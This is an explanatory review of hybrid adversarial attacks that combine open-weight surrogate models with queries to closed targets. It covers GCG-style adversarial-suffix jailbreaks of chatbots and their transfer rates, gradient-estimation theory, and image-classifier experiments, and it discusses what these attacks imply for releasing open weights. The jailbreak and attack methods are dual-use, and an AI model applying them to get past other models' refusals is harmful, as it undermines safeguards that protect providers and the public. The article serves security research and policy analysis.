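# Hybrid attacks on closed AI models: combining an open surrogate model with queries to the target

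## What a hybrid attack is and what it can show about open weights

A hybrid attack is a method of finding inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Attackers use it when they can reach that model, called the target, only through its provider's interface. They do part of the search on a different model and the rest by sending queries to the target. The second model is called a surrogate, or sometimes a proxy, and its parameters (its "weights") are available for anyone to download and run. Security researchers developed the method on image classifiers and in early 2024 extended it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

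Hybrid attacks are relevant to policy on open weights because they use a downloadable model. If they clearly outperform attacks that don't use one, then publishing weights gives attackers some help against closed models, whose weights stay private. The performance gap measures that help.

### Jailbreaks, suffixes and the loss

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to answer anyway. People found the first jailbreaks by hand, often by presenting the request as a game or a story. An adversarial suffix is found by a program, which searches for a string of text that changes the response when added after the request, and the string doesn't have to mean anything.

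A search needs a number to improve. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the probability that the model opens its response with a phrase of agreement. Their reasoning was that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and answer. Write *r* for the request, *x* for the suffix and *y* for the opening phrase. The loss, which is the number the attack tries to lower, is

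L(x) = −log p(y | r, x)

The model produces *y* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so p is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The loss is about 4.6 for an opening phrase with a 1% chance and about 0.7 for one with a 50% chance.

Loss is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is harmful. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) read the answers themselves and found that only 6 of 37 successful jailbreaks of a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the exact phrase the search had aimed for. Attack success rates, the share of test requests on which an attack works, therefore depend heavily on the criterion for success. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply, while Sitawarin and colleagues required an answer that was clearly harmful and would help the attacker, so the two papers' success rates aren't comparable.

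### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can run it as often as they like and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the loss. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

Interfaces differ in how much they return to the attacker. With log-probability access, the attacker gets the probabilities of output tokens along with the text, and can compute the loss above for the target itself. With hard-label access, the attacker gets only the final answer or decision and has to invent a score, for example by asking another language model to grade the answer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts attackers by how detailed this feedback is, whether they can query the target before the real attempt, and what data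 they start with. Someone trying to get malware past a filter they have never been able to test is in a much worse position than someone who can pay for an account and query the target.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most of this literature adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack from Zou and colleagues. Text is awkward to search because an attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel, and can only swap it for a different token. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps at each step, far too many to try.

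GCG therefore works in two stages. It first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token in the suffix, which gives a quick linear estimate of how much each possible swap would reduce the loss, and keeps a few hundred promising replacements for each position. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from that pool, runs the model on each one to get its true loss, keeps the best, and repeats both stages from the new suffix. The second stage is necessary because a token swap is a large jump, and the linear estimate is accurate only for small changes.

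This works well on open-weight models. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests, and it also worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and on 84% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Only the gradient stage needs the weights. The evaluation stage needs one number per candidate, which an attacker can get by querying an interface that gives access to log-probabilities. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) presents GCQ, an attack that divides the work this way. A surrogate model narrows the set of candidates, and queries to the target determine which of the remaining ones is best.

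### Three routes to a closed model

The oldest route is the transfer attack, in which the attacker runs the whole search on a surrogate and then tries the result on the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot, and then tried them on five commercial models with 388 requests. The table gives their success rates in per cent. The "best single suffix" row gives the highest rate that any one suffix reached on each target. This slightly overstates what an attacker could expect, since they would not know in advance which suffix would work best.

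| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best single suffix | 79.6 | 34.5 | 38.4 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Up to four suffixes, any success counts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Transfer depends heavily on the target, with near-total success on GPT-3.5 and almost none on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it an unusually good stand-in for them. The bottom row goes beyond pure replay, because an attacker who tries suffixes in turn and stops at the first success is using the target's answers to choose among them. On PaLM 2, this selection nearly doubled the success rate, though the PaLM 2 tests already favored the attacker by drawing eight answers per prompt.

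Another weakness of replay is that the attacker cannot tell from the surrogate when to stop. In the run that used four source models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, because the search had begun to fit quirks of the surrogates. The loss on the surrogates levelled off without getting worse, so the attacker could detect the problem only from the target's responses.

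A query-only attack uses no surrogate and is guided only by the target's responses. In one family of such attacks, a second language model writes a jailbreak prompt, sees how the target answers and rewrites the prompt. An open-weight model can do the writing, but so can a closed one, so this family doesn't depend on open weights and counts as query-only. In another family, the attack swaps suffix tokens at random and keeps a swap when the target's loss falls. Random swaps don't use a gradient as GCG does, but Hayase and colleagues point out that the gradient is a rather weak signal even in the white-box case, which is why GCG has to check so many candidates. If the target's own gradient is a weak guide, a surrogate's can hardly be a strong one. This is probably the best reason to doubt how much hybrids gain.

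The hybrid attack uses both models. There are three jobs the surrogate can do in it:

- It can supply a starting point. The attacker first finds a suffix that works on the surrogate and begins the query search there, rather than from a string of filler. This helps if the suffix already half-works on the target.
- It can supply a search direction. The attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate and uses it to propose token swaps, as GCG does. This helps if swaps that look good to one model tend to be good for the other.
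- It can filter. The attacker generates many candidates, scores them all on the surrogate for the cost of local computing, and sends only the best to the target. If the surrogate discards three candidates in four, the same query budget pays for four times as many rounds of search, provided the good candidates are among those it keeps.

PAL, an attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, uses its surrogate for all three jobs. The jobs also place different demands on it. A starting point has to transfer to the target only once, while a filter has to rank candidates roughly as the target would throughout the search, even when the text becomes unusual, so a surrogate may well be good at providing starting points and poor at filtering, or the reverse.

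The attacker can also use queries to improve the surrogate, for instance by fine-tuning it on the target's replies, which is an option in PAL. Suya and colleagues distinguish this kind of hybrid from those in which the surrogate helps the query search.

### The counterfactual test

We can learn little about open weights from a hybrid attack's high success rate alone, because the attacker might have done just as well with only queries. To measure the surrogate's contribution, researchers can run the attack with and without the surrogate, keeping the target, requests, success criterion and query budget the same, and compare the success rates.

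Comparing results across papers can easily mislead. The table above shows how much results can change when only the target changes. The feedback available to the attacker matters as much. Suya and colleagues found that published claims of superiority often fail once the older attack gets the same knowledge and access as the newer one. In one case, they reversed a paper's ranking by letting the supposedly weaker baseline use surrogate models.

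"Without the surrogate" can also mean two things. In an ablation, the experimenter removes the surrogate from a hybrid attack and keeps the rest, which isolates what the surrogate adds. But a real attacker with no open-weight model would use the best query-only attack available, which might work quite differently, so an ablation can overstate how much open weights help. The other option is to compare the best hybrid with the best query-only attack. This is closer to the attacker's actual choice, but it mixes the surrogate's effect with every other difference in design. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but where they disagree, the second matters more for policy.

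That leaves the choice of what to measure:

- *Success at a fixed budget* is the share of requests on which the attack works within a set number of queries.
- *Queries per success* is the average or median number of calls to the target that a successful attack needed. It leaves out the failures, so an attack that cracks only the easy requests can look very efficient.
- *Money per success* adds up the provider's charges and everything else the attacker pays for, such as rented processors to run the surrogate.

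Researchers attacking image classifiers mostly counted queries, which was reasonable because their attacks had few other costs. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that query counts are misleading for language models. Most providers charge by the token, so one call can cost many times more than another, and both surrogates and prompt-writing models cost money to run. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that GCG's full search, which takes up to 256,000 evaluations per request, would have cost $18 at GPT-3.5-Turbo's prices, not counting the difficulties of getting a loss from the interface.

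Different measures can rank the same two attacks differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hybrid attack needs 500 queries per request and a query-only attack needs 2,000, that each query costs a twentieth of a cent, and that the hybrid also uses $1.50 of processor time. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the hybrid always succeeds and the query-only attack never does, while with a budget of 2,000 both always succeed. The hybrid uses a quarter as many queries but costs more, at $1.75 per request against $1.00. Which measure matters depends on what limits the attacker. If the provider watches for suspicious accounts and closes them, the main limit is the number of queries.

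### Why the answer matters for releasing weights

Official assessments already raise the worry that open models endanger closed ones. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, says that vulnerabilities found in open models can expose vulnerabilities in closed ones. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), says that attackers might study an open-weight model to find weak points in "similar" closed models. It adds that such flaws are harder to find by running closed models alone, because providers can control and monitor use.

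The 2026 statement cites the GCG paper, which supports it as worded. Suffixes from open models did work on several closed ones, and the word "similar" fits the contrast between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. But the commercial models in that paper date from 2023, and its baselines for them were the bare request and the request plus an instruction to begin the answer with agreement. Zou and colleagues did not run a query-only search against the same closed models, so their paper cannot show that attacking without open weights is harder. The sentence making that comparison has no citation, and the claim, though plausible, needs the counterfactual test.

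In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues make a related argument about fully transparent models, whose developers publish training data and training code as well as weights. They reason that openness may make all models less safe, not only the open ones, because successful white-box attacks can transfer, sometimes even to unrelated models. As evidence of transfer, they cite the GCG paper and HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of automated attacks. They acknowledge that black-box attacks already succeed often, and that much of what defenders know about closed models' weaknesses came from research on open ones, but on balance they think openness currently favours the attacker.

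They reached that verdict because developers cannot patch a language model cheaply or reliably, and because an attacker can keep using an old, vulnerable copy forever. The second reason applies to the open model but not to a closed target, where the provider can replace the model or put a filter in front of it for everyone at once. The argument about harm to closed models therefore depends on how much transfer adds to what an attacker could already do with queries.

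This channel's importance is also limited, because anyone content with what an open-weight model can do will find it easier to fine-tune away that model's safeguards than to attack a closed model. Attacking a closed model with an open one's help makes sense mainly for abilities that only the closed model has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. That lead is short, but it may include the most dangerous abilities.

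The same document discusses judging releases by their "marginal risk", the amount by which a release raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose, and the difficulties of doing so. The counterfactual test follows that logic, but running an attack with and without a surrogate compares a world that has some open-weight model with a world that has none. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model faces a different choice, because people have already downloaded the earlier ones, which cannot be recalled. To inform that decision, an experimenter would let the attacker keep every existing surrogate in both conditions and add the new model to only one. A small difference would not settle whether to publish, since increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up over successive releases.

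## Theory: when a surrogate should save queries

The number of queries a surrogate can save depends on how many the attacker would need without one. Researchers have worked this out most fully for image classifiers, where the attacker can change every input value by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow tiny changes, so it needs a different and cruder calculation.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

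A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. The attacker wants to lower the target's loss L by changing the image x slightly. (Image attacks are usually described as raising a quantity instead, which only flips the sign.) Moving against the gradient of L at x lowers the loss fastest, but a black-box attacker can't compute that gradient.

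They can, however, measure how much of the gradient lies along any direction they choose. They pick a direction u of length 1, move the image a tiny distance σ along it and query the target again. The quantity

(L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ

is approximately the gradient's component along u. The attacker does this for q directions, multiplies each direction by its measured component and adds up the results. If the directions are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), the sum is the gradient's projection onto them, meaning the part of the gradient that lies in the small slice of space the attacker has probed. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that no other estimate built from the same queries points closer to the true gradient.

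The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared cosine between the true gradient and its projection onto the probed directions equals the share of the gradient's squared length that those directions capture. A complete set of d orthonormal directions captures all of it, and each random direction captures the same share on average, so that share is 1/d. The expected squared cosine after q queries is therefore q/d.

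For the image above, 50 queries capture 0.033% of the gradient's squared length, a cosine of about 0.018. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. When the loss is smooth, one well-sized step is guaranteed to reduce it by an amount proportional to the squared cosine. Doubling q doubles both the queries used and the guaranteed progress per step, so in Cheng and colleagues' bound the total number of queries doesn't depend on q. That total is roughly d times the number an attacker with the gradient would need. Their convergence proofs assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex, so the bound is more useful for comparing query counts than for predicting them.

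### Adding the surrogate's gradient

The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient without querying the target. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of that gradient, and let a be the cosine of the angle between v and the target's true gradient. The attacker uses one of the q queries along v and the other q − 1 along random directions perpendicular to v and to each other.

The direction v captures a² of the gradient's squared length. The remaining 1 − a² is spread over the other d − 1 dimensions, and each random direction captures 1/(d − 1) of it on average. The expected squared cosine becomes

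a² + (1 − a²)(q − 1)/(d − 1).

Subtracting q/d gives the gain from the surrogate, (a² − 1/d)(d − q)/(d − 1). The gain is positive whenever a² is greater than 1/d, that is, whenever the surrogate's direction is better than a random one. For the image, any cosine above 0.0026 is enough.

Now suppose a = 0.1, so the surrogate's gradient is about 84 degrees away from the target's. It still captures 1% of the squared length of the target's gradient. A random direction captures only 1/150,528 because there are so many dimensions, so the surrogate's gradient is as useful as about 1,500 random queries. With 50 queries per step, the attacker captures 1.03% with the surrogate and 0.033% without it, a 31-fold difference.

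The 1,500-fold saving applies to a single direction at a single step, and the saving over a whole attack is smaller. Total queries are proportional to the number of queries per step, q, divided by the squared cosine, so at 50 queries per step the saving is a factor of 31. An attacker could approach a 1,500-fold saving by making one query per step and otherwise relying on the surrogate, but that is close to a transfer attack, and it stalls wherever a drops towards zero.

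The figure also assumes that an attacker without a surrogate would probe completely at random, but such an attacker can do better. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can draw a random pattern of 50 by 50 pixels and enlarge it to full size, which leaves 7,500 dimensions to search. If those dimensions hold half of the gradient's squared length (an invented figure), each query captures 1/15,000 of the total, and the same surrogate is worth 150 queries instead of 1,500. The surrogate's value in theory, as in the counterfactual test, depends on how good the best search without it is.

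### How P-RGF weights the surrogate

The method that brought this idea into image attacks, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), is slightly different. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, don't give the surrogate a query of its own. They tilt every random direction towards it:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the tilt. The directions have no tilt on average when λ = 1/d, and they all equal v when λ = 1. The estimate is the average of the q directions, each multiplied by its measured component.

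To choose λ, they minimise the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate. They first rescale the estimate by whatever factor brings it closest, because the attack uses only its direction. This is the same as maximising the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate captures, which is

F(λ) = m² / [(1 − 1/q)·w + m/q]

where

- m = λa² + (1 − λ)(1 − a²)/(d − 1)
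- w = λ²a² + (1 − λ)²(1 − a²)/(d − 1)²

The quantity m is the expected squared cosine between one tilted direction and the gradient. The denominator is the estimate's expected squared length, in units of the gradient's. Its m/q term comes from sampling and shrinks as the attacker makes more queries, while the w term remains. Setting the slope of F to zero gives the best λ:

- If a² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 0 and the attacker ignores the surrogate.
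- If a² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 1 and the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient alone.
- Otherwise, λ = (1 − a²)(a²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2a²dq − a⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1).

The best weight on the surrogate, λ, rises with a, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. For any surrogate that beats a random direction, the best λ falls as the number of queries per step, q, grows, because more queries leave less need for the surrogate. For the 224 by 224 image and 50 queries per step, the attacker should ignore the surrogate when a is below 0.0026 and use it alone when a is above 0.026. At a = 0.1, P-RGF would skip the random probes unless the attacker allowed more than 760 of them per step.

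The attacker doesn't know a, but can estimate it. One query along v gives the gradient's component in that direction. To get the cosine, the attacker also needs the gradient's length. The squared component along a random direction is on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker can estimate the squared length by measuring a few random components, averaging their squares and multiplying by d. Cheng and colleagues use ten random directions and repeat the measurement every ten steps. If the component along v is negative, the attacker reverses v, so a surrogate that consistently points the wrong way is as useful as one that points the right way.

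Attackers need to keep measuring a, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, because it changes during the attack. Using one standard image classifier as the surrogate and another as the target, Cheng and colleagues found that a fell as the attack went on, and the best weight λ fell with it. In their tests, P-RGF with an adaptive λ needed fewer queries than P-RGF with a fixed λ or the version without a surrogate.

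### When a surrogate does harm

The table applies the formulas above to the 224 by 224 image with 50 queries per step. Each entry is the number of random orthonormal queries that would capture the same share of the gradient, so an entry below 50 means the attacker would do better without the surrogate.

| Surrogate's cosine with target, a | Random directions only | P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | P-RGF, best λ | Projection, one query on the surrogate |
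|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 17 | 54 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,478 | 1,505 | 1,554 |

In the middle row, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.01 is about four times better aligned than a random direction, but an attacker who fixes λ at 0.5 still loses two-thirds of their progress. This happens because the attacker puts so much weight on the surrogate that the random directions, which together hold more information, contribute little.

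The projection is much safer, because the attacker measures how much of the gradient lies along v and gives v that weight. If the surrogate is worthless, the attacker wastes one query out of 50. P-RGF with the best λ never does worse than random probing, but it gains less than the projection at a = 0.01, because each tilted direction mixes v with a random part and the attacker can't separate their contributions. The 2019 paper's appendix describes an alternative that avoids most of this loss. The attacker estimates the gradient from untilted random directions, then takes a weighted average of that estimate and v, with each weight roughly proportional to that vector's cosine with the true gradient.

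The same problem appears when the attacker uses more of the surrogate than a direction. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) use the surrogate's entire loss function as a first guess at the target's, then use queries to correct the difference. They prove an upper limit on the attack's regret, which is the total gap between the best achievable loss and the losses of the inputs it tried. The limit is proportional to the size of the target's loss function f when there is no surrogate, and to the size of f − f′ when there is a surrogate with loss function f′. Both sizes are measured in a norm that comes from their statistical model.

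So the surrogate improves the limit only if f′ is closer to f than the zero function is. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions, where Cheng and colleagues show that two random linear functions will very probably fail it. If f and f′ have equal size, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. The paper's remedy is again an adjustable weight, replacing f′ with λf′. With the best λ, the limit can't be worse than without a surrogate, but at a cosine of 0.1 it is only 0.5% better. This cosine compares whole functions, not gradients at a point, so the result doesn't contradict the figure of 1,500 queries. The limit is an upper bound, so a worse limit doesn't prove that the attack itself gets worse.

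A precaution that takes fewer queries is to test the surrogate's suggestion before accepting it. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces SWITCH, which takes a step along the surrogate's gradient and spends one query to see whether the loss improved. If it didn't, the attack tries the opposite direction, which should work when the loss is close to linear nearby. If both directions fail, one version falls back on about 50 random probes. A step then takes one or two queries when the surrogate works and about 52 when it doesn't, so this version uses fewer queries than 50 probes at every step as long as the surrogate works in more than one step in 25. The test checks only whether the loss improved, not by how much, so a nearly worthless surrogate can pass it many times and waste steps.

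### Text: the value of a shortlist

None of these formulas applies directly to an adversarial suffix, because the attacker can only swap tokens. The relevant quantity is how often a swap improves the suffix.

Let p be the share of random candidate swaps that lower the target's loss. An attacker who tests random swaps one query at a time needs 1/p queries on average to find one that helps. If the surrogate first narrows the candidates to a shortlist, and a share s of the shortlist lowers the target's loss, the average becomes 1/s. With p = 1% and s = 3%, it falls from 100 queries to about 33, so a search that needs 200 improvements takes about 6,700 queries instead of 20,000.

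The ratio s/p depends on how the surrogate sorts the pool. Suppose it keeps a share k of all candidates, and the shortlist contains a share h of the good ones. Then s = p·h/k. A surrogate that keeps a quarter of the pool and three-quarters of the good candidates gives s/p = 3, as in the example. Even if it kept every good candidate, the ratio couldn't exceed 1/k, which is 4 here. An attacker can aim for a bigger saving with a shorter shortlist, but then the surrogate's ranking has to match the target's among the best candidates, not just rule out the bad ones.

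The surrogate increases the number of queries needed when h is less than k, meaning that it discards good candidates at a higher rate than candidates in general. If it keeps a quarter of the pool but only an eighth of the good candidates, s is 0.5% and each improvement takes 200 queries, twice as many as without a surrogate. This could plausibly happen late in a search, once the candidates begin to fit the surrogate's quirks, as Zou and colleagues' suffixes did.

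A bad surrogate is harder to compensate for in text than in images because a token swap has no opposite direction to try. The attacker could send the target the candidates that the surrogate rejected, but in the last example only 1.17% of those are good, so an improvement still takes 86 queries instead of 100. Splitting the queries evenly between the shortlist and random candidates makes more sense. This gives up part of the gain, since an improvement at s = 3% takes 50 queries instead of 33, but even a completely useless shortlist then at most doubles the number of queries needed.

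The attacker could also measure s and p during the attack, though this takes longer than measuring a cosine. At the rates in the first example, 300 queries of each kind would yield about nine improvements from the shortlist and three from random candidates. With log-probability access, the attacker could learn more from each query by comparing the two models' losses on the same candidates. But this comparison measures how well the models agree over the whole pool, and a shortlist depends on how well they agree on the top candidates.

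The calculation also treats all improvements as equal, so s/p understates the surrogate's value if the surrogate tends to pick swaps that lower the loss by more, and overstates it if the surrogate picks many tiny improvements.

### Hard-label access

The analysis so far assumes that the target returns a number that changes when the input changes slightly. Under hard-label access, almost every small change to the input leaves the target's decision the same.

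Attacks on image classifiers get around this by measuring g(θ), the distance the original image must move in direction θ before the classifier's label changes. Unlike the label, g(θ) varies smoothly with θ, and a smaller g(θ) means a less visible attack. But finding each value takes a binary search, which needs ten queries to narrow the distance to a thousandth of its starting range.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier shortcut. The attacker turns θ slightly towards a random direction u, goes the old distance g(θ) and makes a single query. If the image still has its original label, the boundary is now further away, and if the label has changed, the boundary is nearer. One query gives the sign of the change but not its size. The attacker then adds up the random directions, each multiplied by the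 sign its query gave. The paper's formula gives an expected squared cosine of (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d, which for large q is about 64% of what full measurements would give. For the image above, 50 sign queries are about as useful as 32 full measurements, a modest loss compared with the extra queries needed for a binary search in every direction.

Losing the sizes reduces the surrogate's value far more. If the attacker adds its gradient as one of the 50 directions, it too gets only a plus or a minus, so it counts for no more than each of the 49 random ones. For a = 0.1, the formula gives an estimate worth about 121 random queries, up from 32 without the surrogate. With full measurements, the same surrogate brought the total to 1,554. The surrogate's gradient alone is worth 1,505, so mixing it equally with the random directions makes the estimate much worse.

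Ma and colleagues identify this weighting as the main unsolved problem in earlier hard-label hybrids, which set the surrogate's weight by trial and error. Their stronger algorithm, Prior-OPT, uses slightly more queries to estimate how good the surrogate is and weights it accordingly. A distance found by binary search can't be differentiated, so to get a useful gradient from the surrogate they take the gradient of an ordinary loss at the point where the surrogate's own label changes. They prove that this is proportional to the gradient they need.

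For chatbots it is much less clear that a surrogate saves queries, because a suffix has no distance to shrink. If the target refuses every candidate in nearly the same words, the attacker can't tell which came closest. Suppose 1% of swaps lower the target's loss but only one in 10,000 visibly changes the reply. The attacker then needs 10,000 queries on average to see one improvement, and a surrogate that tripled the rate of visible changes would save over 6,000. The surrogate could also rank candidates that the target's replies don't distinguish. But it would have to predict which swaps change the reply, and a high s/p for lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that.

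Theory can't give the values of a or s/p for a real closed model either. Cheng and colleagues note that it is usually hard to put a lower bound on how well an arbitrary surrogate aligns with its target, and leave the question to later work. The values depend on the particular pair of models and change during the attack, so someone has to measure them. The formulas also leave out the queries saved when the surrogate supplies a good starting point and the attack can skip some steps.

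## Experiments on image classifiers

The formulas leave out the benefit of a good starting point, and that was the benefit researchers first measured carefully. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, tried three ways of combining a transfer attack with a query search:

- *Starting points.* The attacker makes an adversarial image on the surrogates and sends it to the target. If it fails, the query search starts from that image instead of the original.
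- *Tuning.* The query search leaves the attacker with many images that the target has labelled. The attacker retrains the surrogates on them, hoping that later images will transfer more often.
- *Gradients.* The attacker uses the surrogates' gradients to improve a gradient estimated from queries, as P-RGF does.

Only the starting points taken from the surrogates helped in general. Suya and colleagues never built an attack around the surrogates' gradients, because the cosine between surrogate and target gradients was close to zero on two image collections, and earlier researchers had found the same on a third. In hindsight they gave up too early, because their colour images had up to 3,072 dimensions, where a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is still as useful as about 31 random queries. They did leave open whether a cleverer method could use these gradients.

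### Starting from failed transfers

Suya and colleagues ran their experiments on three image collections, MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). For each collection, the attacker had several surrogates built for the same task as the target, and the target returned a score for every category. To search with queries, they used two existing methods, NES and AutoZOOM, which estimate the target's gradient from those scores.

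The attacks on ordinary classifiers were targeted, so they succeeded only if the classifier chose one particular wrong category, in this case the one it considered least likely. Suya and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, on classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial images to make it resistant.

The table gives the number of queries per success, which is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. The total includes queries on images where the attack failed.

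| Target | Images that transfer directly | Query attack | Queries per success, no surrogates | Queries per success, hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 82% |
| | | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77% |
| | | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% |
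| | | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.1% | AutoZOOM | 50,102 | 49,776 | 1% |
| | | NES | 83,881 | 69,275 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | AutoZOOM | 2,632 | 2,532 | 4% |
| | | NES | 7,371 | 7,317 | 1% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, much of the reduction in queries comes from images that transfer directly, because each of those takes one query. Suya and colleagues tested whether failed candidates also helped by looking only at images that had not transferred. For those images on MNIST, AutoZOOM's query count fell from 3,248 to 770, so a failed candidate was still a much better starting point than the original image. On ImageNet, where hardly any images transferred, nearly all of the reduction came from better starting points. The ImageNet reduction was also the smallest on any ordinary target. Suya and colleagues write that queries fell by at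 least a third on all ordinary targets, but their ImageNet figures come to 32% and 23%.

Starting from the surrogate's candidate instead of the original image rarely made the attack worse. On the ordinary MNIST target, the original image was the better starting point for at most 28 images in 1,000. The worst case was AutoZOOM against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the original was better for 269 in 1,000.

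Tuning the surrogates improved the attack on MNIST but made it worse on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the share of images that transferred rose from 61% to between 75% and 77%, and AutoZOOM needed 194 queries instead of 282. On CIFAR-10, that share fell from 66% to 20% after tuning on AutoZOOM's images and to 41% after tuning on those from NES, and AutoZOOM needed 459 queries instead of 276. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that the query search produces many near-copies of a few images, which make a poor training set. They didn't try tuning on ImageNet because retraining required too much computation.

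### Attackers with many images to choose from

These averages apply to an attacker who needs to succeed on every image. An attacker who wants any ten successes from a large pool can concentrate on the easy images, which a surrogate is very useful for finding. Suya and colleagues call this seed prioritisation, where a seed is an original image.

The method has two phases. In the first, the attacker uses the surrogates to make a candidate adversarial image from each original and sorts the images by how easily the surrogates were fooled. They send each candidate to the target once, in that order, and stop if they have enough successes. If not, in the second phase they rank the failures by the target's loss on that single query and run the full query search on the most promising ones first.

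Suya and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a hybrid attacker who takes the images in random order. A fairer test of the surrogates is a comparison with an attacker who has no surrogates but also attacks the easiest images first, ranking them by the target's loss on the unmodified originals. The paper gives figures for both comparisons, using AutoZOOM.

| Queries needed | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained: 10 successes from 1,000 images | Same target: 100 successes | ImageNet, ordinary: 10 successes from 100 images |
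|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogates, random order | 25,005 | 261,883 | 421,365 |
| No surrogates, ranked by the target's loss | 1,070 | 3,502 | 257,594 |
| Hybrid, random order | 24,054 | 251,917 | 285,855 |
| Hybrid, two phases | 20 | 826 | 78,844 |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates cut the queries needed for ten successes by a factor of about 50, from 1,070 to 20. Comparing the last two rows gives a factor of 1,200, which overstates the surrogates' contribution. Nearly all of the 1,070 queries are used to test each of the 1,000 images once, which the hybrid attacker avoids by sorting the images locally with the surrogates. For 100 successes, the factor falls to about four.

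These gains are large, given that the same surrogates saved only 4% on this target when the attacker had to attack every image. So a surrogate's value depends on whether the attacker needs specific images to succeed. It helps someone trying to get any of a thousand spam images past a filter far more than someone who needs one specific image to get through.

### Using the surrogate's gradient

Experiments with P-RGF, which uses the tilted random directions described by the theory, supported the use of surrogate gradients the same year. Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Their surrogate was ResNet-152, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and the targets were three other standard networks.

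The baseline, RGF, is the same attack with untilted directions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tilt. Cheng and colleagues also ran both versions with patterns drawn at 50 by 50 pixels and enlarged, the technique that helps an attacker who has no surrogate. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks. Leaving out the failures makes little difference because all the success rates were between 97.7% and 100%.

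| Target | No surrogate | P-RGF | No surrogate, enlarged patterns | P-RGF, enlarged patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate cuts the number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 with plain random directions, and by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 when both attackers use enlarged patterns. In both cases the gain is largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family of networks as the surrogate. These gains are useful but far below the factor of 31 that the formulas give for a constant cosine of 0.1. One would expect such a shortfall if the surrogate's gradient becomes less accurate as the attack goes on.

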